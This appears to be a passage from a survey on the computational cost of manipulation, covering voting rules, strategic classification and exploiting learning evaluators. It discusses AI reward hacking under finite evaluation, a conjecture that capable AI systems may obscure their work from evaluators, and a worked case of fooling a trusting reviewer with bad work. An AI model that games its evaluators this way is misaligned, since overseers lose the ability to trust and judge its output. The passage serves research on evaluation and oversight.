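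They tested this on batches of 1,000 simulated manipulable elections. With one manipulator, three candidates and votes that leaned toward a shared ranking, the proportion that met both conditions approached 100 percent for every common rule they tested as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, it still exceeded 70 percent in large elections. With five candidates, STV was the only rule for which they could not show a proportion near 100 percent, partly because their test for it was very conservative. These figures measure how many manipulable elections are easy to manipulate, not how many elections are manipulable.

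Conitzer and Sandholm also mention a rule that would always be hard to manipulate, because it counts a ballot only if the voter has solved a hard factoring problem. But honest voters would have to solve the problem too, so the rule would raise *H* along with *M*, the effort of manipulation.

A separate series of theorems gives a minimum for the share of elections that are manipulable. They assume that each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with all rankings equally likely, and that the voting rule's result differs from that of any dictatorship in at least a share *ε* of elections. *Elections can be manipulated often* (Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan, 2008) covers three candidates and *neutral* rules, which treat all candidates alike. If a randomly chosen voter swaps his true ranking for a random one, he gets a winner he prefers with probability at least *Cε*<sup>2</sup>/*n*, where *n* is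 the number of voters and *C* is a constant. At least that share of elections must therefore be manipulable.

With three candidates, a voter has only six rankings to try, so this result has no bearing on computational hardness. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended it to neutral rules with four or more candidates. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, then removed the neutrality requirement, which many real rules violate when they break ties. In their version, *ε* measures the distance from every rule that can't be manipulated, not only from dictatorships.

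| Theorem | Candidates (*m*) | Rules | Minimum share of random elections that one voter can manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Neutral | *Cε*<sup>2</sup>/*n* |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Neutral | *ε*<sup>2</sup>/(10<sup>4</sup>*n*<sup>3</sup>*m*<sup>30</sup>) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | Any | *ε*<sup>15</sup>/(10<sup>39</sup>*n*<sup>67</sup>*m*<sup>166</sup>) |

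Isaksson and colleagues also showed that a manipulator doesn't need to understand the voting rule. Randomly reordering four neighboring candidates on a random voter's ballot gets that voter a better winner with probability at least *ε*<sup>2</sup>/(10<sup>9</sup>*n*<sup>4</sup>*m*<sup>34</sup>). They conclude that computational hardness can't completely hide manipulations.

These minimums shrink only polynomially as elections grow, so no rule covered by the theorems can make manipulable elections exponentially rare. But for 100 voters, ten candidates and an *ε* of 0.1, Isaksson and colleagues guarantee only that at least one election in 10<sup>42</sup> is manipulable. The true share can be much higher. Under plurality voting with a fixed number of candidates, for example, it is on the order of 1/√*n*.

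Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) caution in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that real votes are far from uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

### Experiments on single transferable vote

Experiments give a better idea of how much computation manipulation takes in practice. Walsh improved the algorithm for manipulating STV and ran it on elections with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters. He used random ballots, ballots that tended to resemble each other, and ballots sampled from real elections, including one in which ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft.

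In almost every election, the program quickly found a successful manipulation or proved none existed. In the largest random elections, it explored about 160,000 branches on average and took about three minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. For comparison, 1.62<sup>128</sup> is more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Long searches occurred only with many voters and many candidates, where one voter could hardly ever change the result.

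Groups have more power than single voters. Walsh found that a group of about √*n* people who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, and that larger groups needed less computation. The group's chance of success rose smoothly with its size, and *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves that this happens under a broad class of voting rules when votes are independent and drawn from the same distribution. In many hard computing problems, the hardest instances cluster where the chance that a solution exists changes suddenly, so the smooth rise suggests that group manipulation may not be hard in practice.

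Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically. Unlike Walsh's manipulators, who knew every other ballot, the networks had only partial information, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda rule but gained little under instant-runoff voting, although a manipulator with full information could gain considerably under that rule.

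Worst-case complexity was a poor predictor of which rules the networks could manipulate. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet the networks learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three methods used to generate votes. Maximin was among the most resistant rules, although the greedy method manipulates it quickly when the voter knows all the ballots. With six candidates there are only 720 rankings to try, so the networks were limited mainly by missing information rather than by the time needed to search.

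Recent research has not overturned this conclusion. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) describes instant-runoff voting as computationally hard to manipulate and, in most settings, rarely manipulable. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) reports that the rule has consistently resisted manipulation by groups better than other classical single-winner rules, in both simulated and experimental elections. Walsh's program found most available manipulations quickly, so this resistance is probably due more to opportunities being rare than to their being hard to find.

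Working out a profitable ballot may still be enough of a burden to discourage strategic voting, as experiments cited in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) suggest. The paper also notes that the best exact algorithm for groups whose members may cast different ballots takes time proportional to *n* times *m*!, where *m*! is the number of possible rankings. Walsh's results for groups don't cover this harder problem, because the members of his groups all cast the same ballot.

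*The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) proves that finding a best strategic response in primaries is NP-complete, but this is again a worst-case result. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) instead analyzes 110 real ranked-choice contests in New York City, Alaska and Portland, with up to 30 candidates, and calculates how candidates could have won with the fewest extra ballots. Such problems are NP-hard in general, but excluding candidates with no realistic chance made these manageable. When only additions below 20 percent were considered, the best plan was always to add ballots for the candidate herself, never to add them for a weak candidate in order to eliminate a rival. Adding ballots is a different problem from misreporting preferences, but here too real elections were easier than the worst case suggests.

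An NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't show that manipulation usually takes a lot of computation. Honest voting always takes less computation than manipulation, but the difference may be only a few minutes on a desktop computer, even under a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate.

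## Gaming a scoring rule compared with real improvement

An honest ballot takes no effort, but people who want a loan, a job or a place at a school usually have to work for it, and gaming the selection takes effort too. *Strategic classification* is the study of how people change what an evaluator sees of them when they know her rule and each change takes effort. Some of its models include both the effort of honest work and the effort of gaming, which is close to comparing *H*, the effort of honest success, with *M*, the effort of manipulation.

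### A model in which every change is gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its students, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

The model is a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their visible features. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features before Jury sees them. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants her decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features.

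Suppose the children who will do well at a school are those from homes with more than 200 books, and a family will buy up to 99 more books to get its child in. If the school requires 300 books, it will admit exactly the children who will do well, but a family that starts with 201 books will have to buy 99 it doesn't need. According to *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), the rule that is most accurate when applicants respond strategically also puts the greatest burden on qualified people.

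In this model, every change to the features counts as gaming because Jury's success depends only on the original ones. If parents read their new books with their daughter and she becomes a strong student, her admission still counts as a mistake. Podimata, in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), calls this the robustness perspective. It suits parents who buy books and never read them, and the review spam on which Hardt and colleagues tested their method, but not a student who studies because there will be an exam.

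Jury can compute a nearly optimal rule quickly if the cost of a change is an amount that depends only on the new features minus an amount that depends only on the old ones, as it is with books. For general costs, getting close to the optimum is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, unless P equals PLS (a class of local search problems), no polynomial-time method always finds even a locally optimal rule, which is roughly one that no small change improves. Both results are about the difficulty of the evaluator's problem. Contestant only has to find the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts, and by assumption he does. This hardness therefore doesn't protect the evaluator, and it may prevent her from finding a good defense.

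### Which kinds of effort a scoring rule can induce

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an evaluator who approves of some kinds of effort but not others. She sees only the features that result from the agent's effort, not how he spends his time.

The agent has a budget of *B* hours and spends *x*<sub>*j*</sub> of them on action *j*. An hour of action *j* contributes *α*<sub>*ji*</sub> ≥ 0 to feature *i*, whose value is

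*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α*<sub>*ji*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score. Her rule must be *monotone*: higher features never lower the score, and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. A *linear* rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight *β*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0 and adds up the results. The agent's *best response* is any way of dividing his hours that gives him the highest possible score.

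Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam score and 2 to his homework score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to his homework score only. If the exam has weight *a* and the homework weight *b*, an hour of study adds 2*a* + 2*b* to his grade and an hour of copying adds 3*b*. Study raises his grade more if the exam's weight is more than half the homework's (2*a* > *b*). If the exam counts for 40 percent of the grade and homework for 60, study adds 2 points an hour and copying 1.8, so the student spends all his time studying. At 30 and 70 percent, study still adds 2 points an hour but copying adds 2.1, so he spends all his time copying. The teacher can therefore get him to study by giving the exam enough weight, without catching anyone who copies.

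In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example, the student can also cheat on the exam, which adds 3 points an hour to the exam only. He can now raise either score faster by cheating than by studying. But to match what an hour of study adds to both scores, he has to spend 80 minutes, 40 cheating on the exam and 40 copying homework. Studying is therefore his best choice as long as the exam and the homework each count for more than a third of the grade. So honest work can be the easiest way to a good overall score even when manipulation takes less effort on every individual measure.

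Now suppose someone leaks a file of answers, and each hour spent memorizing it adds 3 points to both the exam and the homework. In any plan that includes study, the student can replace each hour of study with 40 minutes of memorizing without lowering either result. If he spends the remaining 20 minutes memorizing too, both results rise, and so does his grade under any monotone rule. So no best response includes study, however the teacher sets the weights and whether or not her rule is linear.

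She can still change what she measures. Suppose she adds an oral exam with weight *c*, on which an hour of study is worth 1 point and memorizing the leaked file is worth nothing. Studying then earns 2*a* + 2*b* + *c*, and memorizing earns 3*a* + 3*b*. Studying earns more if *c* > *a* + *b*, so the oral exam has to count for more than half the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general test is the *substitutability* of an action, the fewest hours of any mix of actions that would do at least as well on every feature as one hour of action *j*:

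*κ*<sub>*j*</sub> = min Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *y*<sub>*k*</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α*<sub>*ki*</sub> *y*<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ *α*<sub>*ji*</sub> for every feature *i*, with no *y*<sub>*k*</sub> below zero.

*κ*<sub>*j*</sub> is never more than 1, because an hour of an action can replace itself. For study it is 2/3 when there is a leaked file and no oral exam, and 1 in the other examples. If *κ*<sub>*j*</sub> < 1, the agent spends no time on action *j* under any monotone rule. If *κ*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1, spending the whole budget on action *j* is a best response to some linear rule, though other responses may do equally well. The evaluator can induce a mix of several actions if and only if no hour split among them, in any proportions, can be replaced in less than an hour. The budget and the rate of diminishing returns affect which weights she needs, but not whether suitable weights exist.

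A linear rule is enough because finding the fewest replacement hours is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual here assigns a weight to each point on a feature, chosen so that an hour of study earns as much as possible while no action earns more than 1 per hour. If replacing an hour of study takes a full hour, the dual's optimal value is also 1, so some set of weights lets study earn 1 per hour and nothing earn more. In the example with two ways to cheat, a weight of 1/4 per point gives study 1 and each kind of cheating 0.75. With an adjustment for diminishing returns, these weights define a linear rule. If the replacement takes less than an hour, no monotone rule works, so a linear rule succeeds whenever any monotone rule does.

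This theorem applies to scores, and to one agent or many agents with the same abilities. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) report in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* that nonlinear rules can do more when one rule has to work for people with different abilities. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass-or-fail decisions instead, including cases in which people don't fully understand the rule.

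An evaluator can test in polynomial time whether a particular division of effort can be induced, and find the weights that induce it. Choosing the best division can be much harder. Suppose she has a list of acceptable actions and a concave objective, which means roughly that she values a balance at least as much as the extremes. She can find the optimum in polynomial time if she can induce all the acceptable actions together. She can also do so if the number of acceptable actions is fixed, because she can then try every combination. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard for some concave objectives.

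The proof can be explained with a school that wants its students to study as many subjects as possible. An hour of studying a subject adds 3 points to a student's score in it. Some pairs of subjects have a cram course that adds 2 points an hour to both scores but teaches nothing. A student who splits an hour between physics and chemistry gains 1.5 points in each, and a cram course for the two would give the same gain in 45 minutes. If that course exists, the school can get the student to study physics or chemistry, but not both. The school therefore needs to find the largest set of subjects in which no two share a cram course. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. Here too, only the evaluator's problem is hard, since the student just compares how many points an hour of each activity adds.

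The theorem doesn't determine the rates at which studying and cheating earn points. Applying it to premise 3, that bad accepted outputs take less compute to find than good ones, would mean treating an hour as a unit of search compute. The rates would also have to account for failed attempts, because Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent knows what each action yields before he starts.

### Telling improvement from gaming

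The teacher knows that studying produces understanding and copying doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that evaluators need this kind of knowledge. They classify a response to a rule as improvement if it raises the quality the evaluator cares about, and as gaming if it changes only her prediction of that quality. A rule incentivizes improvement if people's responses to it raise average quality.

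Their example is a company that hires programmers partly based on their contributions to open-source software. Suppose its records show that contributors are more skilled. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may be more likely to contribute. The same records can be consistent with either explanation, but rewarding contributions raises skill only if the first is true.

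Miller and colleagues show that this problem is unavoidable, because anyone who could always design good incentives could also work out what causes what. They imagine an oracle that takes data and the costs of changing each feature, then returns a rule that incentivizes improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose the company knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which. It asks the oracle for a rule that would raise skill when people can change only their contributions. If the oracle returns a rule, contributions cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, skill causes contributions. Asking one question per link reveals the direction of every link in a network of variables, provided that each cause can be changed in some way that improves its effect on average.

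Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se". The evaluator lacks information that more computation generally can't extract from records alone, though an experiment might provide it. The company could pay a random half of its trainees to contribute to open-source projects and test everyone's skills a year later.

A reader of research proposals has the same difficulty. If good proposals tend to include a long section on limitations, this may be because writing one makes researchers notice flaws, or because careful researchers like to write such sections. In the second case, rewarding the sections produces more of them without improving the proposals.

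An evaluator can sometimes get people to improve by rewarding a mere symptom of quality. A high exam score doesn't cause understanding, but rewarding the score works if studying is the easiest way to raise it. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone, so people improve even though the rule uses only the symptom. The evaluator therefore has to know how hard different changes are for people, as well as what causes quality. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) doesn't specify in advance which features are causal. In its model, the same rule can lead to both improvement and manipulation, and which changes count as manipulation depends partly on the rule.

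### When people take the cheapest route

Ahmadi and colleagues assume premise 4, that the optimizer settles on whatever takes the least effort, in their model. Each person takes the action that gets him accepted with the least effort, whether gaming or improvement, unless the effort outweighs what acceptance is worth to him. The evaluator can't see which action he took, but she can choose which criteria to accept.

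For instance, a school might let students graduate by writing a thesis, completing an internship or passing a test. To avoid any unqualified graduates, it can start by offering every option. If some student's easiest route to a diploma is to game one of them, the school drops that option and checks again. It never drops an option it could have kept, because gaming that option would remain the student's easiest route even if the school removed others. The remaining options produce as many qualified graduates as possible, and the procedure takes polynomial time. But Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the problem becomes computationally hard if the school will accept a few unqualified graduates to increase the number of qualified ones.

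They also consider a score with a cutoff. Suppose a bank's applicants can take a money-management course, which makes them more creditworthy and costs $50 for each point it adds to their score. They can also move debt between credit cards, which costs $20 a point and doesn't make them more creditworthy. A loan is worth $200 to them, so they will move debt to gain up to 10 points. The bank can restore its accuracy by raising the cutoff 10 points, but nobody will take the course, because moving debt is cheaper at any cutoff. If the course cost $10 a point, the bank could leave the cutoff alone, and applicants who fell short would qualify by becoming more creditworthy.

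A stricter cutoff can do more to favor improvement over manipulation when manipulation can raise a score only by a limited amount. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) assume that manipulation costs no more than improvement, that improvement tends to raise scores more, and that both gains are uncertain in size. In their simulations with credit-score data, manipulation costs 0.2 of the value of acceptance and adds 7 to 45 points on a 100-point scale. Improvement costs 0.3 of that value and adds 45 to 85 points for an unqualified applicant.

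Suppose for simplicity that all gains within each range are equally likely. Manipulation always takes less effort per attempt than improvement, so an applicant 5 points below the cutoff, who is certain to pass either way, manipulates. At 30 points below, he improves, because improvement always works and manipulation works only 39 percent of the time. If he could keep trying at that distance, each success would take an average effort of 0.51 by manipulation and only 0.3 by improvement. He switches from manipulation to improvement at about 11 points below the cutoff, and beyond about 73 points he does nothing, because even improvement is too unlikely to succeed.

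Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find three patterns of response, depending on the effort required and the gains. People just below the cutoff manipulate in all three. When improvement takes little enough effort, the pattern is like the one above. When it takes moderate effort, people far below the cutoff also gamble on manipulation, while those in between improve. When it takes a lot of effort, nobody improves, wherever the cutoff is set.

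If the cutoff rose by 10 points, the applicant who was 5 points short would be 15 points short, and he would improve instead of manipulating. But someone 70 points short would give up, and a qualified applicant who would have passed by 5 points would now have to manipulate. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under several conditions on the scores and the gains, a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. The higher cutoff leads to less manipulation by unqualified people and more by qualified people, and if improvement is not too difficult, it also leads to more improvement in both groups.

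### An evaluator who can't measure everything

Wang and Huang (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that any optimized AI system will put too little effort into aspects of quality its evaluator doesn't measure, however its developers train it.

In the model, a task has *N* aspects of quality, and the evaluator measures only *K* of them. The system divides a limited budget of effort among the aspects, with diminishing returns on each. The developer gives aspect *i* a true weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the evaluator rewards each measured aspect with weight *r*<sub>*i*</sub>. The system acts as if a measured aspect had weight *λr*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*w*<sub>*i*</sub> and an unmeasured aspect had weight (1 − *λ*)*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is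 how far the system follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real goal.

Suppose a system has 10 hours to write a report. Readability and accuracy matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, and the evaluator measures only readability. Total quality is highest when the system spends 5 hours on each. If *λ* is 1/2 and the evaluator's weight for readability equals the true one, the system gives accuracy half as much weight as readability. It then spends 8 hours on readability and 2 on accuracy, and total quality is about 5 percent below the best possible.

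Wang and Huang prove that in this model, the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured aspects than the best plan would. If the agent's plan and the best plan both put some effort into every aspect, the agent puts strictly less into the unmeasured ones, and total quality is strictly lower. Otherwise there may be no loss, because the best plan might already put all effort into one measured aspect.

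The paper presents its axioms as undeniable, but the proof also depends on an assumption about how the system weighs each aspect, which puts unmeasured aspects at a disadvantage. The model also assumes that each hour of effort improves only one aspect. The student's hour of study improves his exam, his homework and his understanding. His teacher measures only the first two, but with the right weights the student still spends every hour studying. Wang and Huang say that such spillovers reduce the distortion without eliminating it, but they don't prove this, and the student is a counterexample.

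Wang and Huang argue that gaming gets worse as developers give systems more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds an aspect of quality, 10 tools produce at least 55 aspects and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator with five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55 but at most 500 of the 5,050. They prove that the share covered falls toward zero as tools are added, if aspects multiply in this way and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

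Their further conclusion, that gaming becomes more severe as coverage falls, doesn't follow. The proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls and cites the earlier theorem for this, but that theorem doesn't show it, and the claim is false in their model. If the report has 100 equally important unmeasured aspects instead of one, and everything else stays the same, the evaluator covers 1 percent of the aspects instead of half, but the loss of quality shrinks from 5 percent to about half a percent. Readability has diminishing returns and now competes with 100 other aspects, so the system spends only about 4 percent of its time on it.

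Wang and Huang offer only an intuition for their claim that better measurement and better-internalized goals reinforce each other. They also explicitly conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Honest work has diminishing returns, so a system with enough computation may eventually gain more from another hour of confusing the evaluator than from another hour on the task. They haven't shown that a single such threshold exists in general. If it does, an evaluator could be safe from a system with little computation but lose that safety when the system gets more, even if her rule and the system's goals stay the same.

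## Exploiting an opponent whose behavior is known

A system could use spare computation to learn how its evaluator behaves. It would still have to work out how to use that knowledge, because the work it submits now may change how the evaluator judges its later work. Game theorists call the most profitable plan against a given opponent a *best reply*. The sender in Bayesian persuasion plans for a single message, but many evaluators judge the same system repeatedly, and a plan for many rounds can take far more computation to find.

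### Opponents who follow a fixed rule

The usual example of a repeated game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) describes a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Always cooperating earns the player 2 per round. Always defecting earns him 3 once and nothing afterward, and alternating earns 3 and −1 in turn, an average of 1. No plan averages more than 2, so the best reply to this completely predictable opponent is to cooperate.

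Tit-for-tat is a *finite automaton*, which is a machine with a fixed number of states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each move the other player might make. A player who faces a known automaton can find his best response in polynomial time by drawing a map of its states, with an arrow for each move he could make, and finding the loop with the highest average payoff. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem stays polynomial for any fixed number of players but is hard when the number of players is not fixed. The player has to track the states of all the machines at once, and while two ten-state machines have 100 combined states, 20 of them have 10<sup>20</sup>.

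Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that even against a single opponent, finding a best reply is hard in general if the player isn't sure which automaton he faces. Checking whether a proposed reply is the best is also hard. Both tasks can be done in polynomial time if the number of possible automata is fixed in advance. An evaluator who draws her grading rule from a long list may therefore be much harder to exploit optimally than one who always uses the same rule, even if the list is public.

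*Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) studies opponents that act partly at random, with a chance of cooperating that depends only on the last few rounds. If it depends on one round, one of a handful of deterministic replies is always a best reply, so a program can try them all. Longer memories require standard planning software, since a memory of ten rounds allows about a million histories. Most of the paper's problems took seconds to solve.

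In one of their examples, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after both cooperated, 0.5 after only the player defected, 0.2 after only the opponent defected, and 0.1 after both defected. Always defecting earns the player 1.67 per round. Even though he knows the opponent's rule exactly, the best he can do is cooperate every time, which earns him 2 per round and the opponent 3.67.

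Not knowing the opponent's rule is a much bigger handicap. In the game of odds and evens, two players show some fingers at the same time, and one wins if the total is even and the other if it is odd. Against a known automaton with *n* states, a player can run a copy of it, which takes *n* states, and win every round. But *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a single automaton that almost always beats every *n*-state opponent needs roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. For 100-state opponents, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> states instead of 100. According to *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993), a player whose automaton is only polynomially larger than the opponent's gains no lasting advantage in a zero-sum game, because the opponent can choose an automaton at random.

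A player who knows his opponent's rule may still need a more powerful kind of machine than his opponent uses. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton. There may be no automaton that can find this reply, but a general-purpose computer always can. If the opponent can run any computer program, there may be no best reply that a program can play, and *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) identifies the games in which this happens.

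A rule can also be easy to follow but very hard to learn. Suppose an opponent has secretly chosen some positions from 1 to 100. In each game, he makes 100 random yes-or-no moves and counts the yeses at his secret positions. He then makes a last move, which is yes if the count is odd and no if it is even, except that one time in ten he does the reverse. The player wins by guessing this last move. A player who knows the secret positions wins 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't wins half the time.

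Working out the positions from past games is called *learning parity with noise*, and cryptographers have based security schemes on the conjecture that no polynomial-time method can do it. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* that learning a nearly best reply to an unknown opponent who remembers the past is at least as hard as this problem, even in a game with two states and two actions per player. If the opponent reacts only to the current state, ordinary reinforcement learning finds a best reply efficiently. Human evaluators remember the past, but their behavior probably doesn't depend on a hidden parity of it.

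### Opponents who learn

Many evaluators change their behavior as they see how their decisions turned out. The usual measure of a learner's performance is her *regret*, the difference between what she would have earned by taking the single best action every time and what she actually earned. If *B*(*x*, *y*) is her payoff when the other player chooses *x* and she chooses *y*, her regret after *T* rounds is

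max<sub>*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *B*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *B*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>).

A *no-regret learner* uses a method that makes her regret per round shrink toward zero as *T* grows, whatever the other player does. The best-known method is the *multiplicative weights* rule. It keeps a score *S*(*y*) for each action *y*, the total that action would have earned so far, and chooses *y* with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*ηS*(*y*)</sup>. The learning rate *η* sets how strongly she reacts to differences in score. With two actions and *η* = 0.1, she chooses an action that is 10 points ahead with probability 73 percent, and one that is 50 points ahead with probability 99.3 percent.

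Low regret doesn't protect a learner from manipulation. Suppose a reviewer can either trust each piece of work or check it herself, and always learns afterward whether it was good. She gains 1 point for trusting good work, loses 1 for trusting bad work, and gets 0 for checking. A worker submits 100 good pieces and then 100 bad ones. The score for trusting climbs to 100 and then falls by one per round, so with *η* = 0.1 she trusts about 93 of the bad pieces. By the end, the scores for trusting and checking are both zero, and she has lost about half a point on average. Her regret over the 200 rounds is therefore only about half a point, even though the worker fooled her about 93 times.

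The worker needed no search to find this plan. In a game with many options, though, he would have to decide which of the learner's habits to build up, in what order, and when to cash in. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that this can be intractable. They consider an *optimizer* who knows both players' payoffs and faces a learner who uses multiplicative weights. Let *R*\* be the total reward of his best possible sequence of *T* moves, with payoffs between −1 and 1. If P ≠ NP, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that no polynomial-time method guarantees him at least

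*R*\* − *cT* + *o*(*T*),

where *o*(*T*) stands for anything that becomes negligible compared with *T*. His shortfall per round therefore doesn't vanish, however long the game lasts. The learner is completely predictable, so all the difficulty is in the planning.

The proof starts from a version of the traveling salesman problem. A salesman has to visit every city once and return home. Each trip between two cities is worth 1 or 2 points, and he wants the tour with the most points. In the game, the optimizer's moves are trips. The learner can choose trips too, and her score for a trip rises by 1 whenever the optimizer plays it. The optimizer earns the value of her trip if he plays the same trip or one that leaves from its destination. He does best by playing a trip that leaves from the destination of hers and staying with it until she plays it too.

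Each city has two *alarms*, one for arrivals and one for departures, which keep the optimizer from staying in the same few places. An alarm is an action that the learner can choose and that pays the optimizer nothing. It starts with a score of −*k* and gains 2 points for each arrival or departure, so after *k* plays of one trip, the trip and its alarms all have about *k* points. If the optimizer keeps arriving at or leaving the same city much beyond that point, an alarm gets the highest score and he earns almost nothing for the rest of the game. His best plan is therefore to follow a tour and play each trip about *k* times, earning about *k* times the tour's value. A fast method for finding nearly optimal sequences would also find nearly optimal tours, which is an NP-hard problem. Multiplicative weights normally starts with equal scores, so Assos and colleagues add an unpaid move that the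 optimizer plays for most of the game to put the alarms *k* points behind.

The proof of this theorem rules out only a guarantee above 1,069/1,070 of the maximum reward. An optimizer that accepts less can visit the cities in an arbitrary order. Every trip is worth 1 or 2 points, so any tour is worth at least half as much as the best one, and the optimizer gets about half of the maximum reward or more without any search.

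*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the earlier hardness result to *mean-based* learners, who rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. This class includes multiplicative weights and several other common rules, subject to a condition on how large a gap the learner tolerates. The problem stays hard even when the optimizer can choose probabilities for his moves in each round, although linear programming quickly finds the best probabilities to commit to in a one-shot game.

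Their proof uses the maximum independent set problem, the earlier problem of choosing as many subjects as possible with no cram course in common. The optimizer can *activate* a subject, which raises the learner's score for an action that rewards him, or *harvest* it, which collects the reward but lowers that score. For example, he might activate physics for 1,500 rounds, moving its rewarding action from 1,000 points behind to 500 points ahead, and then harvest it for 500 rounds until the lead is gone. Each pair of conflicting subjects has an alarm that counts the activations of both. If he fully activates both, the alarm takes the lead and the rewards stop, so he can harvest in full only from subjects that don't conflict.

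In these games an arbitrary choice can do very badly. The bounds in the proof imply that guaranteeing even 30 percent of the best reward is NP-hard. But the games are contrived, with exactly tuned payoffs and a number of options that grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make good plans easy to find. Assos and colleagues ask whether there is a method whose running time is exponential only in the smaller of the two players' numbers of options. If there is, an optimizer could plan efficiently against a judge who can only accept or reject. Neither theorem separates honest plans from dishonest ones. The best sequence may consist mostly of good work, as it does against tit-for-tat, so the hardness applies to planning in general, not specifically to *M*, the effort of manipulation.

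### Where exploitation takes little computation

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games the optimizer doesn't need to plan ahead and can just make the best move against the learner's current probabilities in each round. Every such move earns at least the *value* of the game, the average reward he could secure against any opponent. Over all rounds, no plan can beat the value by more than the learner's regret in total, because otherwise one of her fixed actions would have done much better than she did. The total reward from this method is therefore within her regret bound of the best possible plan's, and the method is fast whenever the optimizer can simulate her quickly.

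It also wins him very little. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so the game's value is zero. Over a million rounds, a learner who uses multiplicative weights with a well-chosen learning rate has regret of at most about 1,500 points. Even if he exploits her perfectly, he can't take more than that from her, which is less than 0.002 points per round.

Some games that aren't zero-sum are also tractable, and the gains can be large. Assos and colleagues cite work on repeated auctions in which a seller facing a learning buyer gets almost the full value the buyer places on the goods, more than the seller could get from a buyer who planned ahead. Other researchers have found efficient, nearly optimal strategies for setting contracts for a learning worker and for choosing what to reveal to a learning evaluator. Each of these methods relies on the special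 structure of its problem.

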